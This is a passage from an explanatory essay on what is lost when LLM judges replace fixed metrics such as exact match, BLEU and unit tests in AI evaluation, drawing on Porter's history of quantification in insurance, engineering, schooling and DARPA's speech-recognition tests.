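# What is lost when model judges replace fixed metrics in AI evaluation

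## How fixed metrics and model judges score an AI system

AI evaluation means giving an AI system set tasks and scoring what it produces. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a system, companies advertise with them, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses such tests to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Until about 2023, the scorer was usually a person or a fixed metric, which is a scoring rule written in advance that gives the same output the same score whoever applies it. Since then, model judges have also become common. A model judge is a large language model (the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT) prompted to score, rank, or pass or fail the outputs of AI systems. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

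### Benchmarks and fixed metrics

Eriksson and colleagues define an AI benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that a community of researchers uses to compare models. Each item in the dataset pairs an input with a desired output, called the reference, and the metric turns the system's success or failure into a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives GSM8K as an example. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match.

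Exact match gives 1 if the output equals the reference and 0 otherwise. A short program usually cleans the output first, for instance by extracting the final number from a longer response, and this step can fail. While building *JudgeBench*, a test for model judges, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found correct solutions that an automatic check had marked wrong because of minor formatting issues.

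Unit tests do the same job for computer code. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. The benchmark runs the function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and checks that it returns 2.5, then runs it on other lists. The system earns the point only if every check passes. Two programs with no lines in common get the same score if they return the same values.

BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for machine translation, gives partial credit for shared wording. Take all runs of n words in the output, and let p<sub>n</sub> be the share of them that also occur in the reference translation, counting no run more often than the reference contains it. The usual version multiplies the shares for runs of one, two, three and four words and takes the fourth root:

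BLEU = BP × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

BP is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e<sup>1 − r/c</sup>, where r is the reference's length and c the output's. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to match the reference. ROUGE, a related family of metrics for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference reappears in the output.

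Fixed metrics also involve judgment. Someone had to write the reference, pick the lists for the median function, or settle on runs of four words. But they made these choices before any system produced an output, and the same choices apply to every system that takes the test.

### How a model judge works

Many tasks have no single right output. For open-ended questions, wrote Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a rule-based scoring program is extremely hard to devise, and overlap with a reference does not work either. People can grade such answers, but slowly and at a cost, which is the reason that UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* gives for the move to "autograders". (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

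A model judge takes the place of the human grader. In MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues built, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The evaluator puts a question to the system under test and stores its answer.
2. A program pastes the question and the answer into a prompt for the judge. The prompt asks for an impartial evaluation that considers "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail".
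3. Where a reference answer exists, the program adds it. Other benchmarks add a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points.
4. The judge writes a short explanation and then a mark from 1 to 10 in a prescribed format, so that the program can find the number in the text.
5. The program averages the marks. MT-Bench has 80 questions with one follow-up each, so a system's score is the mean of 160 marks.

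The reference in step 3 can matter a lot. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out on its own beforehand, this fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could often solve the problem itself, but the answers it was judging misled it.

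The procedure above yields a single score for each answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. Because judges tend to favor an answer for its position, the judge in MT-Bench's pairwise version compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems, from 15 pairs for 6 systems to 4,950 for 100.

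In rubric grading, a judge scores an answer on several criteria separately. Two 2026 benchmarks on German law show how this differs from giving a single score. The judge in *BenGER* (2026) receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, and scores ten dimensions, including the correctness of the result, the legal grounding and the quality of "subsumption" (applying a legal rule to the facts). The ten scores add up to at most 100 points, and the total is converted to the 0 to 18 scale used in German law schools. *GPBam* (2026) uses three judges from different developers, each of which gives a single score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Its instructions also list things to assess, such as correctness, structure and citations, but leave each judge to combine them into a score. To check both ends of the scale, the benchmark also submits the reference solution itself, the solution to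 a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts.

### One answer, four scores

A system is asked "What causes the tides?", and the reference answer is "The gravity of the Moon and the Sun". The system answers, "Mostly the pull of the Moon, with a smaller part from the Sun." This answer is correct and arguably better than the reference.

Exact match and BLEU both give the answer 0. Ignoring case and punctuation, 6 of the answer's 13 words occur in the reference, as do 3 of its 12 two-word runs and 1 of its 11 three-word runs. None of its four-word runs do, and because BLEU multiplies the four shares together, a single zero makes the score zero. If a second system answers "The gravity of the Moon and the wind", the shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, and BLEU is 0.84. The example is somewhat unfair to BLEU, whose designers meant it for whole collections of translated sentences,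 where such accidents partly even out. Still, anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get the same two scores.

A rubric might award two points for naming the Moon, one for the Sun and two for gravity. The first answer clearly earns three. A judge that counts "pull" as naming gravity gives it 5 out of 5, while a stricter judge gives it 3, and both scores follow the rubric. The answer about the wind gets 4 from both judges because the rubric doesn't deduct points for false statements, though whoever wrote it would probably want it to.

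The last type of score is a holistic mark out of ten, given without a rule for weighing the answer's qualities. One judge may give the first answer a 9 for being correct and brief. Another may give it a 6 because it does not explain why most coasts have two high tides a day. The lower mark has some basis in the MT-Bench prompt, which mentions depth and level of detail but does not specify how much they count relative to accuracy.

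| Method | "Mostly the pull of the Moon…" | "…the Moon and the wind" | Left to the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.84 | Nothing |
| Rubric, 5 points | 3 or 5 | 4 | Whether "pull" means gravity |
| Mark out of ten | Perhaps 6 to 9 | Perhaps 2 to 5 | What counts, and how much |

The last column is what discretion means here: the room a judge has to reach different verdicts while still following its instructions. The fixed metrics leave none, and in this example they get both answers wrong or nearly so. (Exact match is right about the wind, but only because it rejects everything except the reference.)

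In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models as judges with different prompts and rating scales. When the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, their average deviation from human ratings was only 0.11 points on a scale of 1 to 7. But changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points, even after the results were converted back to 1 to 7.

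Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, which is a little high because the true label for 553 of the 600 items came from the judges' own near-unanimous vote. The judges differed more in the direction of their mistakes. The share of errors in which a wrong answer was marked correct varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. A reference answer seems to remove most of the judges' discretion and limit the rest to borderline cases.

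### The form of a score and the way to it

A model judge's verdict is usually a number, so it can be grouped with exact match and BLEU as "quantitative evaluation", but the judge reaches that number by judgment and the other two are computed by a fixed rule. Both rules and judgments can produce either numbers or prose. A failed unit test, for example, may print a line of text ("expected 2.5, got 2") that a rule produced. A teacher's 14 out of 20 for an essay is a number that rests on a judgment, and so is a model judge's 7 out of 10. Even a count can rest on judgment. UK AISI lists the number of mistakes in a response among the things an evaluation may record, and if a judge does the counting, it has to decide what is a mistake.

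On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored 8.99 and the open chatbot Vicuna-13B scored 6.39. Each score is the mean of 160 marks from a model judge. Anyone who averages the same marks will get the same score, which makes it easy to forget that the judge assigned them without a fixed rule. The two decimals come from dividing by 160, not from any precision in the individual marks.

The same language model with the same prompt and settings could in principle return the same mark every time, so a judge that anyone can download and run unchanged is closer to a fixed metric than a panel of professors is. But the prompt is the only part of the scoring rule that people wrote and can read, and it does not determine the mark the way BLEU's written rule does, because another model given the same prompt may return a different mark.

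### MT-Bench and the spread of model judges

Models had been used as judges for only a few months when Zheng and colleagues tested the practice systematically in June 2023. They did so because people strongly preferred chatbots trained on conversations to their base models, but established benchmarks barely reflected this preference. One version of Vicuna-7B, trained on about 3,000 selected conversations, scored 37.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the LLaMA-7B model it was built from scored 35.2. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna scored 5.95 and LLaMA 2.74. Zheng and colleagues cautiously concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

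GPT-4 was tested as a judge on the answers six chatbots gave to the 80 questions, which range from writing and role-play to mathematics and coding. GPT-4 compared all pairs of answers. The human judges were 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each took at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. Agreement was the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time when ties were excluded. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63% on the opening questions, and 66% and 67% on the follow-up questions.

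This result did much to make model judges respectable, but it needs careful interpretation. Leaving out ties removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, presumably the hard ones. The six chatbots also differed widely in quality. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, so the average is less informative about systems of similar quality, the comparison that matters most to developers. Agreement with human votes also doesn't quite show that a judge is right. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a scorer that uses only the surface form of the answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes.

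Wider checks gave mixed results. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets and found close agreement on some tasks, such as instruction following, and almost none on others, such as medical safety. Tan and colleagues tested judges on 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct, and GPT-4o picked the correct one only slightly more often than it would have by guessing. The best judges now do much better. On the same test, *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports scores of 93.5 for Kimi-K3 but only 71.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

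The method spread before most of these checks existed. In the same month as the study, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added MT-Bench scores, which are assigned by a model judge, to a public ranking of chatbots. The same table listed MMLU scores, which are based on an answer key, and a rating computed from 42,000 user votes.

Model judges were common by 2025. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on systems that generate text. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a model judge. In 2025, 46% used one, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of that year's papers checked the judge against people. About 95% of the papers still used automatic metrics, often alongside a judge.

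Yang and colleagues left out tasks where running the output or matching an answer is enough to determine correctness, so their sample overrepresents model judges. Bean and colleagues reviewed a broader set of 445 language-model benchmarks from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact match at least in part, 17.1% used a model judge, and 3.1% used only a judge. Companies also still rely on answer keys in their announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the benchmarks in 139 model releases of 2025. The few in wide use included GPQA Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions; LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming problems with tests; and AIME 2025, which consists of competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

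## Why institutions replaced expert judgment with numbers

Fixed scoring rules are much older than AI, and so is the argument over whether an expert would do better. Schools, insurers and government departments have all moved decisions from people who knew the subject to procedures that a clerk could follow. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that strict rules took hold in business and government for political reasons, and that the sciences picked up some of their habits there. This reverses a common explanation, that institutions were copying physics because measurement had worked so well in it.

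### Porter's thesis

Porter argues that experts bind themselves to rules when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgment. Secure experts also calculate, but they set the result aside when they think it is wrong. Rounded Globe's *Ted's Numbers* calls the thesis "thoroughly counterintuitive" because it traces the appeal to numbers in modern democracies to their weak state bureaucracies.

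Income tax shows why institutions replace expert judgment with rules. A state could ask citizens to contribute a fair share, or let experts decide what each person owes. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, concedes that such "accountant-kings" might do a better job than the tax code. But their decisions would differ from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So tax authorities write volumes of rules, which nobody believes measure what is fair, because leaving the decisions to experts would require more trust than people have.

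Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest. American accountants were not an elite by that definition. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that published figures often mislead without an expert's interpretation and that investors should rely on professional judgment. But regulators feared that without standard categories, investors would lose confidence in accounts. The profession eventually set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new stock market regulator, from dictating everything to it.

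Porter finds the same pattern within science. Parapsychologists, whose claims almost everyone doubted, were among the first psychologists to adopt formal statistical tests, along with educational psychologists, who had to satisfy parents and school principals. High-energy physicists had less need of such protection. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that they rely heavily on a nuanced evaluation of one another. The contrast is imperfect, because particle physicists, who are not generally considered a weak profession, also use a fixed threshold of five standard deviations for announcing a discovery.

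### Mechanical objectivity

"Objective" can mean true, unbiased, or independent of the person judging. Porter is concerned with the third meaning, which he describes in a summary of his work as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective". Its strict form, mechanical objectivity, means following explicit rules so that the result does not depend on who applies them.

The term "mechanical objectivity" comes from the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who introduced it in *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) and developed it in their book *Objectivity* (2007). They studied scientific atlases, collections of reference pictures that teach botanists, anatomists and others what to look for. In the eighteenth century, a good atlas showed the ideal type of a plant or a skeleton, and the naturalist had the artist correct the peculiarities of the individual specimen.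 From the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists came to believe they should resist the temptation to make such corrections. They wanted a procedure, ideally a machine, that would keep the observer's wishes from influencing the image.

One of their examples is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who studied the splashes of falling drops. For years he drew them from the image that a flash of light left in his eye, and his drawings showed neat, symmetrical crowns. When he photographed the splashes in 1894, they turned out to be irregular. He had been drawing an ideal splash and treating the irregularities as accidents.

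Daston and Galison's history continues into the twentieth century, when atlas makers in several fields decided that unedited images were of little use to beginners and turned to what the two historians call trained judgment. A 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings by Frederic and Erna Gibbs, for instance, was meant to train readers to diagnose by eye, using subjective criteria. Daston and Galison treat mechanical objectivity mainly as an ideal of restraint that scientists imposed on themselves, while Porter puts more weight on outside pressure. The two accounts are compatible, because a profession under attack has good reason to treat restraint as a virtue.

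Mechanical objectivity is not the same as accuracy in either account. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of drunk driving in *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The law is meant to prevent impaired driving, but it sets a limit of 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Drivers become impaired at different levels, some below the limit and some above it. The limit remains in use because anyone with a breathalyzer gets about the same result.

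### Actuaries, state engineers and the Army Corps

Porter's main evidence comes from three groups of experts who all worked with numbers, but some could keep more control over those numbers than others.

British life insurance was in a bad state in 1853. Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004) reports that none of the 47 companies that provisionally registered to sell it in 1845 still existed in 1887. A House of Commons committee questioned actuaries, who calculate how much money an insurer must hold to pay future claims, about how the public could know whether a company's financial reports were accurate. The actuary Samuel Ingall replied that "the best security is the character of the parties giving them", and the statistician William Farr assured the committee that "actuaries are gentlemen".

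These answers sound complacent, but the actuaries also had a technical argument. Each company chose its customers, so its death rate differed from those of the general population and other companies. In 1852, the Institute of Actuaries had called the idea of a fixed rate of mortality "evidently untenable" (McFall, 2011, *A 'good, average man'*). If the Institute was right, applying one formula to every company would misstate the position of most of them. According to Ravetz, the actuaries added that too much openness might alarm the public unnecessarily.

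They largely won, though the committee did recommend one fixed number, a minimum paid-up capital of £10,000 for new companies. The actuary Hendriks thought even this requirement was too weak. In *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance*, he pointed out that about 200 offices were then insuring lives for some £150 million, and that the proposed minimum would stay the same however much a company insured.

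The victory lasted less than twenty years. After a large insurer, the Albert, collapsed in 1869, Parliament passed the Life Assurance Companies Act of 1870, which required companies to publish accounts and a summary of their actuary's report in a prescribed form. The Spectator welcomed the first official digest of these reports, which it thought would let "an ordinary man" choose an insurer intelligently for the first time. The actuary still chose the mortality table and the interest rate, but had to state both where rivals and customers could see them.

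French state engineers are the most instructive case because they knew more mathematics than the actuaries or the Americans and were bound by fewer rules. The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, which built the country's roads, bridges and canals, recruited from the École Polytechnique, where much of the French elite trained. The Corps's engineers worked out how to measure the benefit of public works a century before American law required such measurements.

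In 1832 Claude-Louis Navier valued a canal by multiplying the tons it carried by the saving per ton over road transport. If a canal carries 100,000 tons at 4 francs a ton and the road costs 10 francs, his method gives a benefit of 600,000 francs. In 1844 Jules Dupuit objected that much of the traffic exists only because the canal is cheap. If 20,000 tons would have gone by road anyway, their owners save 6 francs a ton. The owners of the other 80,000 tons would not have paid 10 francs, and if they would have paid 6 on average, they gain only 2 francs a ton. The benefit is then 120,000 + 160,000 = 280,000 francs, less than half of Navier's figure.

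Nobody forced the Corps to settle on one of these methods. Its engineers argued about them among themselves, and its senior members weighed the calculations along with everything else they knew about a project. Christianity Today's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), a review of Porter's book, mentions struggles at the Corps's school between advocates of different mathematical styles. An institution can tolerate such disagreements as long as outsiders accept its decisions.

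The US Army Corps of Engineers could rely on expert judgment for a while. It planned dams, levees and canals, and the members of the congressional committees that oversaw it wanted projects for their districts and asked few questions. A flood control act of 1936 then required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorize it. Spending also saw a huge increase in the same period, which attracted opponents.

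Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism. They told Congress that the Corps had exaggerated the value of its power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railroads, which competed with canals for freight, made the Corps explain its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates. Porter notes that these opponents won few of these disputes but made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

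The Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency that built irrigation dams in the West, did more damage. Both it and the Corps wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the project to whichever agency's purpose, flood control or irrigation, would bring the greater benefit. But the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. The Corps finished the dam in 1954.

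Federal water agencies concluded that they needed uniform methods. In 1950 a committee of these agencies issued a common manual, the Green Book, and over the next decade the agencies hired economists to make the calculations more consistent. Porter (2015), in *Quantification in the History of the Social Sciences*, adds that the engineers had to put money values on human life, health and scenery to make their figures defensible, and that whatever they left unquantified tended to play no part in the decision.

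| | British actuaries | French state engineers | US Army Corps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main challenge | Parliament, after company failures | Little that threatened their authority | Utilities, railroads and a rival agency |
| What they relied on | Professional character | Elite training and state office | Support in Congress |
| Result | Kept their methods, but had to publish them from 1870 | Calculated and kept their discretion | Accepted uniform rules |

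Three cases chosen by one historian cannot prove a general law, and the countries differ in many other ways. The best evidence is the change within the American case. The Corps employed the same kind of engineers before and after 1936, but its methods were loose until strong opponents attacked them.

### Hides, bushels and school marks

Institutions adopt fixed rules because of distance as well as distrust. Nguyen takes an example from *Trust in Numbers*, which drew on the Polish economic historian Witold Kula. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family. To measure one, an assessor had to know how fertile the soil was, how many fish were in the river and how much difference a drought would make. A farmer could therefore learn something useful from a plot's size in hides. An acre is only an area, but a stranger can measure it, and an official in the capital can add it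 to acres from elsewhere. Nguyen says societies tended to gain portability and lose context as they moved from local government and hides to central bureaucracies and acres.

Kula's research also shows that a numerical measure can still leave room for bargaining. In eighteenth-century Europe, a town often fixed its official bushel to the town hall to settle disputes. But the amount of wheat a buyer received also depended on how the vessel was filled. The seller might pour the wheat from a height, which packed it down, and local customs governed whether to heap it above the rim and by how much. Porter reports that people often negotiated over the measure instead of the price. Before the French Revolution, people organized petitions for fixed measures to protect themselves against the discretion of local lords. The metric system was partly a response to these petitions, although its designers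 also had grander aims.

Schools had the same problem with marks. In 1912 the American psychologist Daniel Starch and the education professor Edward Elliott studied how teachers marked copies of the same two English papers. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that, across 142 responses, the marks for a single paper varied by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. Twenty-two teachers failed a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed.

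When Starch and Elliott repeated their study with mathematics in 1913, the marks varied even more than they had in English. They had expected more agreement because they saw English essays as a matter of taste. According to Meadows and Billington, they suggested that some teachers took the untidy appearance of the script into account and others ignored it. Even when a problem has one right answer, teachers still have discretion over the mark if the instructions do not say what else counts.

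Brimi's own experiment tested whether training and shared criteria would help. Ninety teachers in one American school district learned to assess writing by seven named traits, such as organization and word choice. Brimi then asked each of them to build a rubric from the traits and mark the same student essay out of 100. The 73 who used that scale gave marks from 50 to 96, which shows how much discretion can remain when teachers assess writing by the same traits. The experiment is not a fair test of rubrics in general, because the teachers set their own point values and some ignored the instructions. The essay also argued against legal abortion, so some teachers may have marked the opinion rather than the writing.

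One response was to take the marking away from teachers. Frederick Kelly wrote his 1914 dissertation on how much teachers' marks varied, and a year later he published the Kansas Silent Reading Test, which is often called the first multiple-choice test. Scorers used an answer key and did not have to judge the answers themselves. In Porter's account of mental testing, standardized measures also had a political role, because they gave principals more authority over teachers and reassured parents who suspected a school of holding their child back.

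### How AI research got its shared tests

AI research adopted fixed scoring after its funders lost confidence in researchers' accounts of their progress. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Its makers had selected the sentences, and the program had a vocabulary of only 250 words. The press was impressed, and American agencies then spent about $20 million on machine translation.

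In 1964 the agencies set up a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, to assess the machine translation research they had funded. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is usually known by the committee's initials, ALPAC. The committee compared recent translations of ordinary scientific text with the 1954 samples and found the older ones more readable. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and most American funding ended. The committee had no fixed metric to support this conclusion, and the best available method was a panel of human judges. For an experiment in an appendix, the psychologist John Carroll had readers rate translated sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale.

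In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?" He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In his view, they built a system, showed that it did something, and learned little from it that anyone else could use. He thought the field attracted money through glamour and deceit.

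The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded speech research between 1971 and 1976. The contractors' systems handled different subjects, such as document retrieval and travel budgets, so their results were hard to compare. DARPA then let the program lapse. When it returned to the field in the mid-1980s, its program manager Charles Wayne insisted on shared tests. All teams received the same recordings for training. The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, then tested them on new recordings and scored every team's output with the same software.

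The score was the word error rate. The program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the words the system replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "do not send the ship to the gulf", which has eight words, and the system produced "do not send a ship to gulf". It replaced one word and left out another, so its error rate is 2/8, or 25%.

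The linguist Mark Liberman, who worked in the field at the time, explained the design as an answer to Pierce. In a 2010 obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek, he wrote that a neutral agency with a fixed metric protected the sponsor against glamour and deceit. The teams also had to reveal their methods to one another when the results came out, so everyone learned something. Many researchers disliked the arrangement at first. Over the following years, error rates fell steadily, and DARPA and NIST extended the method to other tasks. In 2002, NIST began using BLEU to evaluate machine translation, the field that ALPAC had nearly ended.

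This history fits Porter's thesis closely. Speech researchers depended on a sponsor that had good reason to doubt them, and they accepted a rule that limited what they could say about their own work. But they might have wanted automatic scoring even if everyone had trusted them, because it let them test every small change to their systems within hours and without paying a panel of listeners.

### Do rules win because they predict better?

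The main alternative to Porter's explanation is that institutions adopted rules because the rules were right more often than experts. A great deal of evidence supports the claim that rules often are more accurate. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions by clinicians, who form an opinion from a person's test results and history, with predictions made by a clerk who puts the same facts into a formula fitted to earlier cases. He found about 20 studies, on questions such as who would succeed in training or commit another crime. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

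William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. Greater experience did not close the gap. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview information, even though many consider interviews their best source.

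Institutions replaced expert judgment with formulas partly for consistency. A formula gives the same answer whenever it is given the same facts, while a person may judge the same case differently the second time. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinicians distinguishing psychotic from neurotic patients. For most of them, the formula was more accurate than the clinician. The formula captured each clinician's general policy without the variation in how the clinician applied it from case to case.

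Meehl also described the best argument for letting a person overrule the formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on most Friday evenings. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl thought people see such exceptions far too often. The studies suggest that most of the exceptions experts make don't improve their predictions.

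However, the timing of their adoption is hard to explain if rules spread because they were accurate. Edmond Halley published a usable table of death rates in 1693, but McFall notes that almost 70 years passed before an insurer used such tables to help set premiums by age. Older companies held out for decades longer. They had some reason to, since the early tables were poor. The one most companies later relied on put life expectancy at birth at 24. Most clinicians kept trusting their own judgment after Meehl published his results in 1954, and their profession had enough authority to let them. The Army Corps, by contrast, adopted strict rules without any evidence that they predicted a dam's benefits better than the Corps's own engineers did.

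Meehl's comparison also requires an outcome to check predictions against, such as whether a prisoner on parole commits another crime. There is no such outcome for the mark of an essay or the value of a landscape, so nobody can show that a rule for scoring them is more accurate in Meehl's sense. Porter's explanation is therefore more plausible for much of what institutions score. Where outcomes do exist, institutions that adopted rules for political reasons may well have gained accuracy as a side effect.

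Meehl's results concern methods of combining information, and that information can include human judgments. For example, a formula may use a nurse's rating of a patient's mood. So when an expert scores each item on a rubric and a fixed rule adds up the scores, only the addition is mechanical.

### Discretion in the choice of what to count

A different objection is that numbers move discretion to the people who decide what to count, rather than removing it. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made this case through the history of classification systems, including the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death. Nguyen retells some of their examples. The system has separate categories for falls from playground equipment, a chair, a wheelchair, a bed and a commode. For falls in nature, it has a category for cliffs and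 puts everything else, including falls from haystacks and trees, under "other fall". A statistician can apply these categories perfectly and still produce counts that reflect an urban view of what is worth knowing. Early death statistics could also include only as many causes of death as the form had lines.

The Kings River dispute supports Bowker and Star. Each agency produced numbers by its own rules, and those numbers favored its own project. The word error rate is a smaller example, since every score depends on somebody's decision to count all words equally. A system that drops "the" from "do not send the ship to the gulf" gets an error rate of 12.5%. So does a system that drops "not", although that reverses the meaning.

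The objection is right about where the judgment went, but moving it still made a difference, because a choice made in advance applies to everyone alike. Porter told Triple Canopy that welfare officials who decide by their own sense of need may favor people close to them, even without ill will, and that this is especially bad for people whom others see as different. A rule can be unjust to a whole group, as the disease categories are to farm workers, but it makes it harder for officials to single out one applicant.

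A written rule also gives critics something to attack. Bowker and Star could count the categories for falls because they were published. Publishing a rule also helps people who want to exploit it. Porter describes tax law as an endless contest in which accountants find loopholes and the authorities write new regulations to close them. Fixed rules work best when few people have a strong interest in getting around them, which is seldom true of a test that companies use to advertise their products.

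### Five services of a fixed rule

In these cases, fixed rules gave institutions five benefits besides a number. An institution that goes back to judgment has to get each one another way or do without it.

- Scores travel. A buyer who has never seen the land knows what an acre is, and a reader of NIST's results did not have to know the engineers or hear the recordings. This is what portability means.
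- Scores hold over time. The bushel on the town hall was the same vessel in spring and in autumn, and an error rate from one year's test could serve as the baseline for the next if the recordings and the scoring rule stayed the same. The service has limits, because, as Nguyen reports Daston's view, explicit rules do well only while circumstances do not change much.
- Scores ignore persons. A multiple-choice key has no column for the pupil's handwriting or family, and NIST's software counted a famous laboratory's errors in the same way as anyone else's.
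- Scores can be challenged. The railroads could dispute the Corps's interest rate without calling its officers dishonest. When the only security for a figure is "the character of the parties", as Ingall told Parliament, it is hard to question the figure without insulting somebody. Contestability requires stated grounds on which a particular score could be wrong.
- Someone is answerable. The 1936 act made the Corps responsible for a specific finding, so Congress knew whom to summon and what they should have done. Accountability of this kind can also turn into an excuse, since an official who followed the rule can blame the rule. It depends as well on outsiders with the power to ask, and if Porter is right, an AI laboratory without such outsiders will have little reason to bind itself.

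## The argument that model judges make fixed metrics unnecessary

A supporter of model judges can accept this whole history and still argue that it no longer matters for AI evaluation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Fixed metrics produce scores that strangers can use, but they do so by discarding context that a good judge would consider.
2. Institutions accepted this loss because judgment that takes context into account was expensive, and nobody could repeat it in the same way across thousands of cases.
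3. Language models make this kind of judgment cheap and repeatable.
4. The reason for using fixed metrics has therefore lapsed.

Some evaluators already start from similar premises. A report on autograders by RAND, an American research institute, begins with the problem that evaluating open-ended tasks is often "bottlenecked by naïve automatic metrics or costly human grading", then tests five ways of building a model judge.

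### What fixed metrics leave out

The claim about context comes from Nguyen's article in Issues in Science and Technology, which uses an example from teaching. Nguyen gives every student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. The comments can suit the student. A paper that tries to be original gets comments on its originality, and a future journalist gets more advice on the writing. The comments can also refer to things that only someone who was in the classroom would understand. The letter grade omits all of this, but a law school can understand it and, unlike the comments, average it with grades from other courses.

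The letter grade isn't a fixed metric, though. Nguyen reads the essay before grading it, so the context affects the grade and is lost only when the judgment becomes a letter. A fixed rule excludes the context from the start. Nguyen once asked a researcher developing AI to make "good art" how the project defined it. The researcher said they used Netflix data on how many hours people had spent watching, which meant nobody on the project had to judge any art.

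A model judge can consider context while scoring, but a mark of 7 out of 10 contains no more of that context than a letter grade does. A judge can also write comments, and another model could summarize thousands of them, which may weaken Nguyen's point that comments cannot be aggregated.

Software is a demanding test of the claim about context because unit tests are among the best fixed metrics in AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared them with human review in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received a description of a real issue and wrote a change to the project's code. METR ran tests that the agent had not seen, written by the developer who wrote the original human solution. For one randomly chosen attempt per task, researchers also read the change and decided whether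 the project could merge it (adopt it into its code) without substantial further work.

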